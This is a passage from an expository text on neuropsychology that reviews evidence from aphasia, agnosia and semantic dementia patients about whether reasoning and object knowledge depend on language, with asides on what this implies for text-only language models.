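The network also explained why many patients who have lost knowledge of living things do not know what animals are used for either, such as which one provides wool. If they had lost only visual knowledge, facts like this should have survived. But units in the network need input from one another to reach their correct values. With most of the visual units gone, the few functional units for an animal no longer got enough input, so functional knowledge was impaired too.

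Both double dissociations revealed a real division inside the network, but not where the tasks suggested. The same could happen with language and reasoning. A double dissociation between them would be good evidence against the explanation that both rely on a single resource, one more than the other. It would not show that they share nothing, or that "language" and "reasoning" are the right names for the dissociated parts.

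### Four claims about thinking without language

Suppose a woman learned chess from a book, later lost her language in a stroke, and still plays as well as ever. Her case might seem to support any of these claims:

1. She does not need language to play chess now.
2. Healthy people do not use language when they play chess.
3. She did not need language to learn chess.
4. A system with nothing but language could not play chess.

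Only claim 1 follows. Healthy players might silently talk themselves through their moves, while she may have switched to picturing the board. Davies notes that patients can sometimes reach normal scores by using their intact abilities in a new way. Researchers have to study healthy players to find out what they do, for instance by recording whether their language areas are active during a game.

Her case is even weaker evidence about learning, since she had language when she read the book. Two parts of the mind can work independently in an adult even if one needed the other to develop. But reading the book doesn't prove that she needed language to learn, because she might have learned by watching other people play. People who grew up without a language would provide better evidence.

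Claim 4 matters most for text-only models, and people often confuse it with claim 1. The woman's case shows that the rest of her brain can play chess without her language system, but not whether a language system could play without the rest of the brain. A patient with the opposite problem, who speaks fluently but can no longer play, wouldn't settle that question either. That patient's language system may never have learned chess because other parts of the brain were already doing the job.

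Research on reading shows how this can happen. The spelling of "mint" is a good guide to its sound, while "pint" is an exception. Davies describes a network by Plaut and colleagues that learned to pronounce all 2,998 words in its training set, exceptions included, directly from their spelling and with no access to meaning. The researchers proposed that when a second pathway, through meaning, also contributes, the direct pathway doesn't need to learn all the exceptions. If the pathway through meaning is then damaged, the reader mispronounces the exceptions that the direct pathway hasn't learned. So what a pathway can do alone after an injury is a poor guide to what it could have learned if it had been alone from the start, as a text-only model is.

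### Deciding whether an ability is intact

Even claim 1 requires knowing how well the patient really performs. Researchers usually compare the patient's score with those of a small group of healthy people, called controls. The standard method is a test that the psychologists John Crawford and David Howell published in 1998:

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}}$$

Here $x$ is the patient's score, $n$ is the number of controls, and $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The researcher looks up the result in a $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom to estimate the share of healthy people who would score lower than the patient. The square root and the $t$ distribution both account for the uncertainty in using a small group to estimate the scores of the healthy population.

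Suppose 16 controls average 40 points on a reasoning test, with a standard deviation of 5, and a patient with aphasia scores 31. Then

$$t = \frac{31 - 40}{5\sqrt{17/16}} \approx -1.746$$

With 15 degrees of freedom, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires a value below −1.753, so the patient narrowly misses the cutoff for impaired reasoning. By the same calculation, about 95% of healthy people would reason better than this patient. If the patient also does terribly on a language test, a careless researcher might still report that language is impaired and reasoning intact.

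A non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a deficit, and the test often misses large deficits. If an injury lowers someone's score by two standard deviations, the test has about a 58% chance of detecting the deficit with 16 controls. An unlimited number of controls would raise this only to about 64%, because people's scores differ before they are injured. Someone who started one standard deviation above average can lose two and still score within the normal range.

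In *Bayesian Multilevel Single Case Models using 'Stan'*, Scandola and Romano point out that the Crawford–Howell test cannot support the hypothesis that there is no deficit. They offer Bayesian models that can measure the evidence both for and against a deficit.

One significant result and one non-significant result do not establish a dissociation either. If the controls had the same average and spread on both tests, a patient who scored 30 on language and 32 on reasoning would have a significant deficit in language only, even though the scores differ by just two points. *Wanted* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, 2003) therefore proposed stricter definitions, which according to Davies include a significant difference between the patient's two scores. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that only this difference is logically necessary for a dissociation.

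Reasoning doesn't have to be intact to support claim 1. If guessing would earn 10 points on the reasoning test, a patient with almost no language who scores 31 is still reasoning without language. The patient may have lost the other nine points because language used to help, or only because the stroke also damaged something nearby.

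## Aphasia: reasoning after language is lost

S.A., a retired police officer, was 45 when an infection led to extensive damage in the language areas on the left side of his brain. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues tested him more than twenty years later for *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021). He had to match sentences such as "the man kills the lion" to pictures, and got 49 of 100 right when he heard the sentences and 42 when he read them. Guessing would have got about 50 right. He could not name any of the 60 pictures he was asked to name aloud.

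S.A. has global aphasia, but he does well on difficult puzzles. Studies of him and a few similar patients are the main evidence that an adult can reason with very little language. Because studies of patients cannot show how healthy people reason, researchers often combine them with brain scans of healthy adults.

### Finding the language network

The language network is a group of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, that respond to speech, writing and sign language but only weakly to most other demanding tasks. Its position varies from person to person, so a spot that handles language in one brain may do something else in another. Researchers who average many brains can therefore easily mix up neighbouring areas.

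Researchers use a short task called a localiser to find each participant's language areas. The participant lies in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, and reads sentences alternating with lists of pronounceable nonsense such as "bizby acworrily midaral". Ivanova and colleagues started with the broad regions where language areas usually lie. In each region, they selected the 10% of points where that person's response to sentences most exceeded the response to nonsense. They then measured how those points responded to a different task.

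The language network's most important neighbour is the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become more active when almost any task gets harder. The two networks lie next to each other in the left frontal lobe.

### Logic puzzles

In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) gave healthy adults in a scanner three kinds of puzzle, with at least 17 people attempting each kind.

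In the list task, participants saw that 5 7 turns into 7 5 7 and 6 8 turns into 8 6 8, and had to work out what 8 4 2 becomes. The rule might be to copy the last number to the front, giving 2 8 4 2, or to mirror the list, giving 2 4 8 4 2. Feedback after each answer let participants rule out wrong guesses. After eight problems, the researchers revealed the rule and asked participants to apply it to two more, to compare finding a rule with using one.

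The second task used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Here is an easy one: if the block is large, then it is not yellow; the block is large; therefore, it is not yellow. A hard one has the same first premise, but the second premise is that the block is yellow, and the conclusion is that it is not large. The sentences are about equally complex, but the hard argument requires reasoning backwards. Half the syllogisms used nonsense words, as in "If the tep is ag".

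In the matrix task, participants looked at four geometric patterns and picked the one that broke a rule. In the easy version, they only had to spot a shape that looked different.

If people reason in language, the language network should respond more strongly when the reasoning gets harder. The table gives the increase in its response for each comparison, as a percentage change in signal.

| Comparison | Extra response |
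|---|---|
| Sentences against nonsense words | 1.55 |
| Finding a list rule against applying it | 0.26 |
| Hard against easy syllogisms | −0.04 |
| Hard against easy patterns | 0.15 |

Only the differences for sentences and list rules were statistically significant, and the difference for list rules was about a sixth as large as the one for sentences. The language network responded strongly to both kinds of syllogism, but about as strongly as it did to ordinary sentences of similar length. It seems to process the wording of the problem, while other areas carry out the deduction. The multiple demand network responded to the list and matrix tasks, while hard syllogisms activated a different set of frontal and parietal areas.

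Kean and colleagues then gave the list task, on paper, to S.A., by then 78, and to G.S., a 50-year-old man who had had a stroke two years earlier. Both performed near chance on tests of grammar and could not reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Lucky guesses can hardly explain these scores, because each answer is a whole list of numbers. G.S. also drew diagrams of some of the rules he had found.

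Neither man differed significantly from healthy people of similar age. That alone would not prove that their reasoning was intact, because the statistical test used for single patients misses many deficits. Their scores on a standard version of the matrix test, in which the patient chooses the missing piece of a pattern, are more convincing. S.A. scored 25 out of 30, which is 2.3 standard deviations above average for his age and roughly in the top 1%. G.S. scored 26, which is 1.8 standard deviations above average for his age and roughly in the top 4%.

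The patients could not attempt the syllogisms, because syllogisms are made of sentences. The evidence that they can reason deductively therefore comes from the matrix puzzles, which also require guessing a rule. Kean and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a test without words that requires only deduction.

### Who did what to whom

People need to understand events, including who is acting on whom, much more often than they need to solve logic puzzles. English uses word order to convey who is acting on whom. Ivanova and colleagues tested this understanding with 40 pairs of line drawings. One drawing in a pair might show a cop arresting a criminal, and the other a criminal arresting a cop. Both contain the same two characters, so judging which event is plausible requires working out their roles and knowing what police do.

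Twenty-one healthy adults looked at pictures of events and judged either whether the event was plausible or whether the picture was drifting left or right across the screen. Their language networks responded more strongly when they judged plausibility, even though the pictures contained no words. This difference was larger for sentences describing the same events.

People seem not to need language to understand such pictures, though the scans alone might suggest that they do. S.A. and another man with global aphasia, P.R., did well with the same drawings plus one extra pair, but badly when they had to say whether a sentence matched the picture. Guessing would give 50% on either task.

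| Task | S.A. | P.R. | Healthy controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pictured event plausible? | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Does the sentence match the picture? | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% |

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the brain uses the language network for this task but does not need it. Healthy people may partly put the picture into words and use what they know about phrases, such as that "is arresting" follows "cop" more often than it follows "criminal". Losing this extra information might explain why the patients scored slightly lower.

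When compared with the 12 controls using the Crawford–Howell test, P.R.'s score gives a $t$ of about −2.8, well past the cutoff for impairment. S.A.'s score gives about −1.2, which does not reach the cutoff. So P.R. understood most of the events with almost no grammar, though less well than a healthy person would.

The two men might also have developed a new way of understanding pictures after their injuries. Ivanova and colleagues doubt this, because healthy people are slow to put pictures into words and do so only after recognising what the pictures show. Even if the men did develop a new method, it would work without most of the language network.

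### Arithmetic, other minds and sorting

Much of the earlier evidence comes from Rosemary Varley of University College London, a co-author of both studies above. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes her experiments, in which S.A., P.R. and a third man, S.O., were sensitive to order and nesting in arithmetic but not in English. P.R. solved problems such as 50 − ((4 + 7) × 4). The answer is 6, but someone who ignored the brackets and worked from left to right would get 212. All three men could tell 7 − 2 from 2 − 7 and 20 ÷ 5 from 5 ÷ 20, but none could tell "the man chased the dog" from "the dog chased the man".

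Varley and her colleagues also tested reasoning about causes. S.A. saw a picture of a car that had hit a tree and had to choose the likely cause of the crash from an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. On a related test, which involves arranging pictures to tell a story, he scored at the 84th percentile and another patient, M.R., scored at the 64th.

Testing whether patients understood other people's beliefs was harder because the usual question contains the word "think", so the researchers first taught S.A. a way to answer. He guessed how many balls were in a bag while looking at a card with a thought bubble and the word "think", then counted them while looking at a card that read "really". They then showed him, for instance, a pillbox full of buttons and asked what someone else would think was inside. He made some mistakes but did well above chance, and M.R. got five out of five on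 similar questions.

Another patient, S.T., played a game on a three-by-three grid in which one player has to show the other where to put a token, using only the movements of their own token. S.T. succeeded about 80% of the time in either role.

Language might be especially useful for sorting objects. The psychologist Gary Lupyan and a colleague proposed that a word such as "yellow" helps people focus on one feature and ignore the rest. They found that people with aphasia had particular trouble picking out things that share a single feature, compared with things that share many, such as animals.

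Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, repeated this experiment with 11 people who had aphasia of varying severity and found no such difference. They then tested five people who could name at most 11 of 60 pictures. Two of them, who named one and four pictures, still sorted objects by a single feature with 95% and 91% accuracy, within the normal range. The other three scored between 79% and 88%, though one of them scored just as low on the richer categories. In healthy adults, the language network responded no more to sorting than to reading nonsense words.

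A person can therefore be unable to say "yellow" and still pick out yellow things. But the experimenter read each category name aloud and left it on the screen, so the patients must have understood at least some of the names.

### The same few patients

These studies tested fewer patients than their number suggests, because some patients took part in several. S.A. took part in the studies of causes, beliefs, arithmetic, pictured events and list rules, and P.R. in those of arithmetic and pictured events. One of the two successful patients in the sorting study may also have been S.A. Benn and colleagues do not identify him, but he was a 73-year-old man who had been injured 27 years earlier, and both facts fit S.A. Kean and colleagues thank S.A. for more than three decades of contributions to research.

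One well-studied patient is enough to show that a person can reason without grammar. Kean and colleagues also point out that milder cases would be less informative, because those patients might be reasoning with whatever language they had left. But if S.A.'s brain was unusual even before his illness, every study that includes him has the same problem. G.S. is therefore valuable as a new patient with a different injury and similar results.

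These patients can't show how often reasoning survives severe aphasia. Someone who has lost both language and reasoning would struggle to follow the instructions of a long experiment, so researchers are probably more likely to study people who can still reason. Researchers need larger groups of patients to estimate what usually happens.

### Groups of patients who reason badly

In studies of larger groups, people with aphasia often do poorly on tests without words. Gainotti reviews decades of these studies in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?* (2021). In his own work, patients with aphasia were only slightly impaired at grouping pictures of fruit or of red things, but much more impaired at finding the item that belonged to both groups, such as a cherry. The patients who did worst tended to have trouble with word meanings. Gainotti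 cautions that this does not prove that the language problem caused the reasoning problem.

In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) argue that language supports reasoning. They compared people who had aphasia after a stroke in the left half of the brain with people who had a similar stroke but no aphasia. In one test, the patient matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which counts, and hears only "correct" or "incorrect" after each match. Once the patient has found the rule, the examiner changes it without warning. Patients with aphasia found an average of 2.6 of six possible rules, while those without aphasia found 4.4. Patients who had more trouble understanding speech tended to find fewer rules.

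Baldo and colleagues also used the picture-story test on which S.A. had done well. The 37 patients with aphasia scored 35%, compared with 61% for the 23 patients without it. On a test that involves less reasoning, spotting what is missing from a drawing, the scores were 49% and 69%. This difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damage.

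This contrast is weaker than it looks because, as with single patients, one significant and one non-significant result do not establish a difference. By the published norms, five of the 37 patients were clearly impaired at arranging the stories and seven at spotting missing parts, so the patients' difficulties were not limited to reasoning.

Baldo and colleagues also describe Chelsea, a woman born deaf who had no hearing aids and no exposure to language until she was 32. Unlike the stroke patients, she had no known brain damage. She was average or better at spotting missing parts, copying designs with blocks and doing jigsaws, but consistently poor at putting pictures in order to tell a story. On another matrix test, she solved every item that only required completing a visual pattern, but 20% of those that required reasoning about relations.

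Chelsea had also never been to school, which could explain part of her difficulty. Her parents, who had left school after the sixth and ninth grades, scored normally, but even six years of school is very different from none. Even if her lack of language was the cause, her case does not contradict S.A.'s. He had used language for 45 years before he lost it, whereas she grew up without any, so language could be important for learning to reason but unnecessary for an adult who has already learned. Chelsea later acquired a good English vocabulary but very little grammar, so her language was somewhat like S.A.'s, although their reasoning scores were very different.

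### How much language the patients have left

Baldo and colleagues have a good explanation for why their results differ from Varley's, which is that "severe" means different things in the two groups of studies. Baldo's severe patients understand little speech, cannot produce meaningful sentences and fail to match single words to pictures. Most of them have Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech may flow easily but makes little sense. Varley's patients have mainly lost grammar and the ability to speak, but they still understand many words.

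Ivanova and colleagues' own figures support this. S.A. matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture and P.R. matched 61, where guessing would give about 16. With written words, S.A. matched 62 and P.R. matched all 66. Both were also above chance, though far from perfect, at judging whether two words meant the same thing.

So S.A. and P.R. have not lost all language. Baldo and colleagues accept that people can reason without grammar, and their patients whose main problem was grammar often reasoned well. But none of the seven patients with the worst comprehension found more than one rule in the card test. Baldo and colleagues suspect that patients like S.A. can still talk to themselves silently, even if they can't say the words aloud. In one study they cite, 82% of patients who mainly had trouble producing speech reported hearing the right word in their heads.

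Silent words without grammar probably wouldn't be enough to solve the list puzzles or the nested arithmetic. A person might silently say "reverse", but would still need a way to apply the rule to a new list. The scans also count against this explanation for healthy people. According to Benn and colleagues, the language network responds to single words and to inner speech, so people who solved puzzles by talking to themselves should show a clear response there, but people doing the matrix task didn't.

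The published cases do not establish that reasoning can survive the loss of words as well as grammar. That would require a patient who fails to match words to pictures but still solves matrix puzzles. Baldo and colleagues searched their records for a patient with severe comprehension problems and intact reasoning, and found none. Such a patient would also be hard to test, because the examiner would have to explain everything by gesture and example.

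### Damage to neighbouring areas

Kean and colleagues answer the group studies with the usual objection to evidence from associations. A stroke that destroys part of the language network will often also damage the multiple demand network next to it, so the same patients will lose both language and reasoning. Baldo and colleagues allowed for the size of the damage, but this does not remove the problem, because two strokes of equal size can damage different areas.

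This reply is convincing for damage to the frontal lobe, but less so for damage to the temporal lobe. In an earlier study, Baldo and colleagues had found that poor scores on relational matrix puzzles were associated with damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe, whereas the multiple demand network is in the frontal and parietal lobes. They concede that separate networks for language and reasoning might overlap in that part of the temporal lobe.

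A study of sounds suggests that this part of the brain does more than process language. In *Neural resources for processing language and environmental sounds* (2003), Saygin, Dick and colleagues had patients with aphasia listen to either a sound, such as a cow mooing, or a spoken phrase, such as "cow mooing", and choose the matching picture. Patients who were bad at one task were usually bad at the other. The correlation was 0.74 for accuracy and 0.95 for reaction time, though anyone who is slow to press a button will be slow in both tasks. The size of the damage did not predict performance.

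Saygin and colleagues conclude that language shares resources with the processing of other meaningful sounds. But damage to the upper back part of the left temporal lobe, traditionally considered a language area, reduced accuracy more for these sounds than for speech. This is evidence against treating damage there as a purely linguistic injury. The region might contain one shared system or separate systems close together, and in either case damage could cause non-verbal deficits alongside aphasia.

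One patient's results suggest that understanding language and recognising sounds are at least partly separate. J.W. matched all the phrases correctly but only 88% of the sounds, and he still had severe trouble with sounds when retested nine months later. Saygin and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Nils Varney that found the opposite pattern, in which some patients had impaired comprehension of speech but recognised sounds normally. The two studies used different tests, so their results don't form a strict double dissociation, but they make it unlikely that a single ability explains both skills.

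### What happens when inner speech is blocked

Experiments on healthy people avoid the problem that brain damage in aphasia can also affect regions near the language areas. In a verbal-interference study, participants solve problems while repeating irrelevant words or nonsense syllables, which makes it hard to talk to themselves. Baldo and colleagues report that this disrupts reasoning much more than tapping a rhythm does. If the two tasks are otherwise equally distracting, the difference must come from the loss of inner speech.

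Kean and colleagues object that many studies never establish that tapping is as distracting as repeating syllables. Researchers would need to match the two distractions for difficulty, show that repeating syllables reliably disrupts the reasoning task more than tapping does, and show that tapping can disrupt some other task. Kean and colleagues add that repeating syllables mostly occupies areas that control and perceive speech sounds, which lie outside the language network, so such a study could not show that people reason with words and grammar.

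These are good objections to the claim that people think in sentences. They are weaker against the claim that silently repeating things helps people remember them, since that probably involves speech sounds. Someone working on a hard puzzle may rehearse "not colour, try shape" to keep track of what has failed. Baldo and colleagues claim only that language facilitates reasoning, and Kean and colleagues also allow that words can help people store intermediate results, as digits and diagrams can.

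How much language helps reasoning also seems to depend on the person and the task. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on matrix puzzles, and another in which inner speech helped European American participants reason but could hinder East Asian American participants.

Together, the results from patients and brain scans are strong evidence that adults can reason without grammar or speech. It is less certain that they could reason without understanding any words. Language probably helps with some problems, especially those that involve keeping track of several things. All these patients learned language long before they lost it, so their success doesn't show whether people need language to develop the ability to reason.

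### Whether thought has its own language

If S.A. does not reason in English, he must reason in something else. In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in a language of thought, an inner code with its own symbols and rules for combining them. Nobody speaks this code or has to learn it. Fodor pointed out that animals and infants think without speaking. He also argued that learning a first language means forming hypotheses about what its words mean, and that a child needs some medium to form them in.

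These arguments were largely theoretical, and Adams thinks that global aphasia supplies evidence for them. His reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. Patients with global aphasia have thoughts with a complex structure.
2. They cannot use the structure of English or any other natural language.
3. Therefore their thoughts get this structure from another code, the language of thought.

The pictures of the cop and the criminal fit this argument well. Fodor noted that anyone who can think that A is related to B in some way can also think that B is related to A in that way, and he proposed that this is because both thoughts use the same symbols in a different order. S.A. and P.R. could tell a picture of a cop arresting a criminal from one of a criminal arresting a cop, although they could not make this distinction with sentences. The nested sums are also good examples, but the brackets on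 the page supply some of the structure.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The patients show that structured thought does not need English, but such thought does not have to consist of ordered symbols. Someone could represent the arrest as a mental picture or scale model of the scene, with one figure holding the other's arm. Adams himself notes that, as far as he can remember, Varley does not mention the language of thought in her papers.

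Despite the title of their paper, Kean and colleagues leave open how people reason. They consider theories in which people simulate a situation in space, reuse templates from past experience or manipulate abstract symbols. They find one version of the language of thought especially promising, in which thoughts work like small computer programs that can handle probabilities. They suggest that further brain scans could help decide between the theories, since people who reason by simulation should use the brain areas for visual and spatial imagery.

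## Agnosia, semantic dementia and blindness: knowing words and recognising things

S.A., the retired police officer with global aphasia, understood pictures that he could not put into words. Visual agnosia causes roughly the reverse problem, in which people can describe an object well but fail to recognise it when they see it. In semantic dementia, people keep speaking grammatically while they lose their knowledge of the things they talk about. People blind from birth know a good deal about colours without ever having seen one.

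### Seeing an object without recognising it

*Intact Visual Imagery and Impaired Visual Perception in a Patient* (Behrmann, Moscovitch and Winocur, 1994) traces the usual division of visual agnosia into two kinds to Heinrich Lissauer, who proposed it in 1890. In apperceptive agnosia, the eyes work but the person cannot form a proper percept of the object. In associative agnosia, perception is close to normal, but the person cannot connect what they see with what they know. Clinicians traditionally tell the two apart by asking the patient to copy a drawing, which people with apperceptive agnosia cannot do.

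D.F. has severe apperceptive agnosia. Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 damaged areas on both sides of her brain that process shape. According to *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, she has trouble telling one shape or orientation from another, but sees colour, texture and brightness normally. McCarthy and Warrington (1986), in *Visual associative agnosia*, describe a patient with associative agnosia who had good language, vision and perception but had difficulty recognising common objects by sight.

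Some patients don't fit neatly into either category. C.K., whom Behrmann and colleagues studied, was taking a master's degree in history when a car accident injured his brain in 1988. A few years later, he named 16 of 23 objects by sight, mistaking a padlock for an earring and a smoking pipe for a straw. He did worse with line drawings, naming 18 of 60, and could not read any of 24 printed words. But with his eyes closed he identified all 23 objects by touch, and he could define every one when he heard its name. He defined a duck as "an animal, marine life, with webbed feet and a bill".

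C.K. copied drawings accurately, so by the traditional test his agnosia would be associative. But he copied them slowly, line by line and in an odd order. When he copied a printed sentence, he reproduced the typeface instead of using his own handwriting. When Behrmann and colleagues drew four objects on top of one another, he could not trace the outline of any of them. He seemed to see the parts without being able to tell which belonged together. Researchers call this integrative agnosia. Another well-known example is H.J.A., a stroke patient whom Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch studied for many years. C.K. recognised all 17 famous people in a set of photographs, so his problem did not extend to faces.

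C.K. still knew what things looked like. He correctly said whether 20 animals had long tails for their size and whether another 20 had floppy or upright ears, facts that people rarely put into words. In another test, Behrmann and colleagues read out the names of two objects, such as a banana and a spider, and asked which was larger. He got all 30 pairs right. When he saw drawings of the same pairs to scale, he got only 19 right, which is not reliably better than guessing.

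They also asked him to draw 30 objects that he had failed to recognise in line drawings. Other people could easily recognise 29 of his drawings. When C.K. saw the drawings again later, he could not identify any of them.

So a person can know in detail how an object looks and still not recognise it. But C.K. had learned how objects look by seeing them, not from words. He had seen normally for more than 25 years and probably answered many of the questions by picturing the objects. This kind of knowledge may also fade without new visual experience. Over 16 years, H.J.A.'s drawings from memory and his descriptions of objects got worse, although he still made almost no mistakes when he only had to choose between possible answers.

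### Recognising an object without naming it

A person with optic aphasia recognises a hammer by sight but cannot find the word for it. They find the word more easily when they hold the hammer or hear one described. *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* (Veronelli, Bonandrini and colleagues, 2024) describes A.A., an 81-year-old woman whose stroke damaged visual areas on the left side of her brain. She named 12 of 25 objects by sight and 22 by touch.

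Many of A.A.'s errors repeated an earlier answer. After correctly naming a pencil sharpener, she called a pair of tweezers and a battery "pencil sharpener", and an old telephone token a "pencil sharpener of the past". Veronelli and colleagues think the words "of the past" show that she understood something about the token, since people no longer use such tokens. She also sorted 32 pictures into animals, vegetables and tools without a mistake.

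A.A.'s result on the Pyramids and Palm Trees test is harder to interpret. In this test, the person looks at a picture and chooses which of two others goes with it. In one item, the picture is a pyramid and the choices are a palm tree and a pine tree. The drawings don't show that pyramids and palm trees are both found in Egypt, so the person has to know this already. A.A. got 35 of 52 items right, where guessing would give 26. She seems not to have fully understood the pictures, which would suggest associative agnosia.

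But the stroke had also left A.A. unable to see the right half of her field of view. In 25 of her 35 errors on a similar test, she chose the picture on the left when the one on the right was correct. Veronelli and colleagues add that healthy people may solve such items partly by thinking of the word "Egypt". If so, someone who cannot easily get from a picture to a word could fail a test that contains no words.

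They attribute A.A.'s naming problem to a weak connection between the right half of her brain and the language areas on the left. Because her left visual areas were damaged, the right half had to process what she saw. It could work out roughly what an object was, but the stroke had also damaged fibres that carry visual information to the language areas. Some information about meaning probably crossed by another route, but not enough to select the right word. When the examiner said a word and A.A. only had to find the matching picture, the word supplied the missing information, and she got 38 of 40 right.

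Researchers disagree about whether optic aphasia is a separate condition from agnosia. Larrabee, Levin and colleagues (1985), in *Visual agnosia contrasted with visual-verbal disconnection*, compared two patients who had trouble naming things they saw. One could still match colours to objects and understand mimed actions, but the other, who had agnosia, could do neither. *Optic aphasia with pure alexia* (1998), however, suggests that optic aphasia may be a mild form of associative agnosia.

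A.A.'s case provides some support for that idea. She could mime how to use all 15 objects on a list when she heard their names, but only seven when she saw them. Someone who fully recognised a hammer by sight should be able to show how to use it without knowing its name.

### Knowing the colours of things

Brain damage can separate three abilities that involve colour: seeing colours, naming them, and knowing what colour things usually are. The patient A.A. scored only 17 out of 30 at naming patches of colour. But she pointed to the right patch every time the examiner named a colour, and she gave the usual colour of all 40 things she was shown in uncoloured drawings. Veronelli and colleagues contrast her with an earlier patient who could name colours but had trouble recalling what colour objects were. The earlier patient had a form of colour agnosia, in which people lose knowledge about colours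 they can still see.

Other patients have lost their colour vision through brain damage but still know the colours of things. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reviews cases of both kinds. It also raises the possible objection that a patient may say grass is green only because the words "grass" and "green" often go together. The same doubt arises when a language model says that carrots are orange.

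Choosing questions carefully can reduce this problem. Behrmann and colleagues asked C.K. the colour of 20 things whose names have no strong link to a colour word, such as the inside of a cantaloupe melon, and he got all of them right.

It is unclear how much this knowledge depends on language. In *Colour association and "colour amnesia" in aphasia* (Varney, 1982), 50 people with aphasia had to identify the usual colours of objects in line drawings. About half of those who had trouble understanding language performed normally, so the task does not seem to require good comprehension. But everyone who did badly also had trouble understanding what they read.

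*Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* found that patients with more damage to the fibres connecting visual areas to a language area in the left temporal lobe tended to be worse at judging the colours of objects. Even sighted people may therefore rely partly on language to store or retrieve what they know about colours.

### One store of meaning or several

C.K.'s case fits the theory that each person has one store of knowledge about things and several routes into it, from sight, touch, hearing and words. On this theory, his accident damaged the route from sight and spared the store. According to *Verbal and non-verbal semantic impairment* (Senaha, Caramelli and colleagues, 2007), Alfonso Caramazza and Argye Hillis defend a single store. Tim Shallice argues for separate stores of visual and verbal meaning.

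McCarthy and Warrington also came to favour separate stores for visual and verbal knowledge. They argued that a broken connection could not explain their patient with associative agnosia. If they were right, the patient may have lost visual knowledge itself but kept verbal knowledge of the same objects.

The two theories make different predictions about the effects of damage. If there is only one store, a patient who has lost what it contained about padlocks should have trouble with both the word "padlock" and a picture of a padlock. If there are two, a patient could lose the verbal knowledge and keep the visual knowledge.

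Senaha and colleagues think that E.H.O., a retired biology teacher aged 66, had lost only verbal knowledge. In one task, she had to choose which of three things went with a target, for example whether a key, a rose or a bowl went with a padlock. In another, she sorted land animals by habitat, size and ferocity. She did each task once with words and once with pictures.

| Task | E.H.O. | Healthy controls |
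|---|---|---|
| Matching related things, words | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| Matching related things, pictures | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting animals, words | 61.1% | 93.5% |
| Sorting animals, pictures | 97.2% | 90.7% |

The sorting results are more convincing because the controls found the two versions about equally hard. A difference in difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain why E.H.O. did so much worse with words.

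Her results could also fit a single store in two other ways. A drawing of an animal may show teeth or claws, which help a person who knows little about the animal guess that it is fierce, whereas its name gives no such help. E.H.O.'s problem might also have been in the route from words to the store. She could tell real words from invented ones, and she sometimes said that a word was familiar but she could not get at its meaning. Senaha and colleagues admit that the step from a spoken word to its meaning is hard to test separately.

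Fourteen months later, E.H.O. was worse with words and had begun to make mistakes with sounds and pictures. When first shown a drawing of a lock, she could not name it but knew that a key goes into it. Now she had no idea what the lock was, and she wondered whether a drawing of asparagus was an animal. Increasing damage to a single store would explain this decline, but so would a disease that spread from a verbal store to a visual one.

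### Semantic dementia

By then, E.H.O. had semantic dementia. Elizabeth Warrington described three patients with the condition in 1975, and it got its name in 1989. Many neurologists now call it the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, a group of diseases that begin with a gradual loss of language. *Clinical, Anatomical, and Pathological Features in the Three Variants* (Montembeault, Brambati and colleagues, 2018) reports that semantic dementia affects the front part of the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain, usually the left more than the right.

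*Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases* (Senaha, Caramelli and colleagues, 2007) found that all 19 patients spoke fluently, with normal grammar and pronunciation. On average, they repeated 99.7% of words correctly but scored only 72.4% on a test of understanding words, and they named about 10 of 60 pictures. They scored 89.2% on a test of understanding sentences, which mainly measured their grasp of grammar. The patient with the lowest score had to ask what words such as "pushes" and "pulls" meant.

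Nearly half of the 19 patients could still read regular words aloud but mispronounced exceptions like the English word "pint". This fits the proposal that healthy readers rely partly on meaning to pronounce such words.

Language tests alone can't show whether patients have lost knowledge or only words. The Camel and Cactus test therefore uses pictures. It is related to Pyramids and Palm Trees and has four choices per item. In one item, the person sees a camel and has to choose the plant that goes with it, the cactus.

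Hoffman, Evans and Lambon Ralph (2014), in *The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge*, studied seven patients, six of whom took this test. The six scored between 24 and 49 out of 64, while healthy people averaged 59.1 and guessing would give 16. The patients might have used words to help them, as healthy people may do in Pyramids and Palm Trees, so the test does not exclude language completely. But losing the names of things would not explain why E.H.O. eventually forgot that a key goes into a lock.

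Six of the seven patients could still solve puzzles that did not require knowledge of particular things, scoring between 29 and 34 out of 36 on a set of coloured matrix puzzles. One of them, E.T., scored 29, although she matched only 14 of 64 spoken words to the right picture, where guessing would give about six. She had lost most word meanings, whereas S.A. and the other patients in the aphasia studies who still reasoned well had largely kept them. But semantic dementia usually spares grammar, so her case does not show that someone can reason after losing both word meanings and grammar.

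In *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming*, Rogers, Graham and Patterson (2015) found that patients with semantic dementia could distinguish very similar colours normally but had trouble sorting colours into categories. Their perception and memory were normal for red, green and blue but impaired for the colours in between. Knowledge of categories therefore seems to affect some tasks that appear purely visual.

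### The hub account

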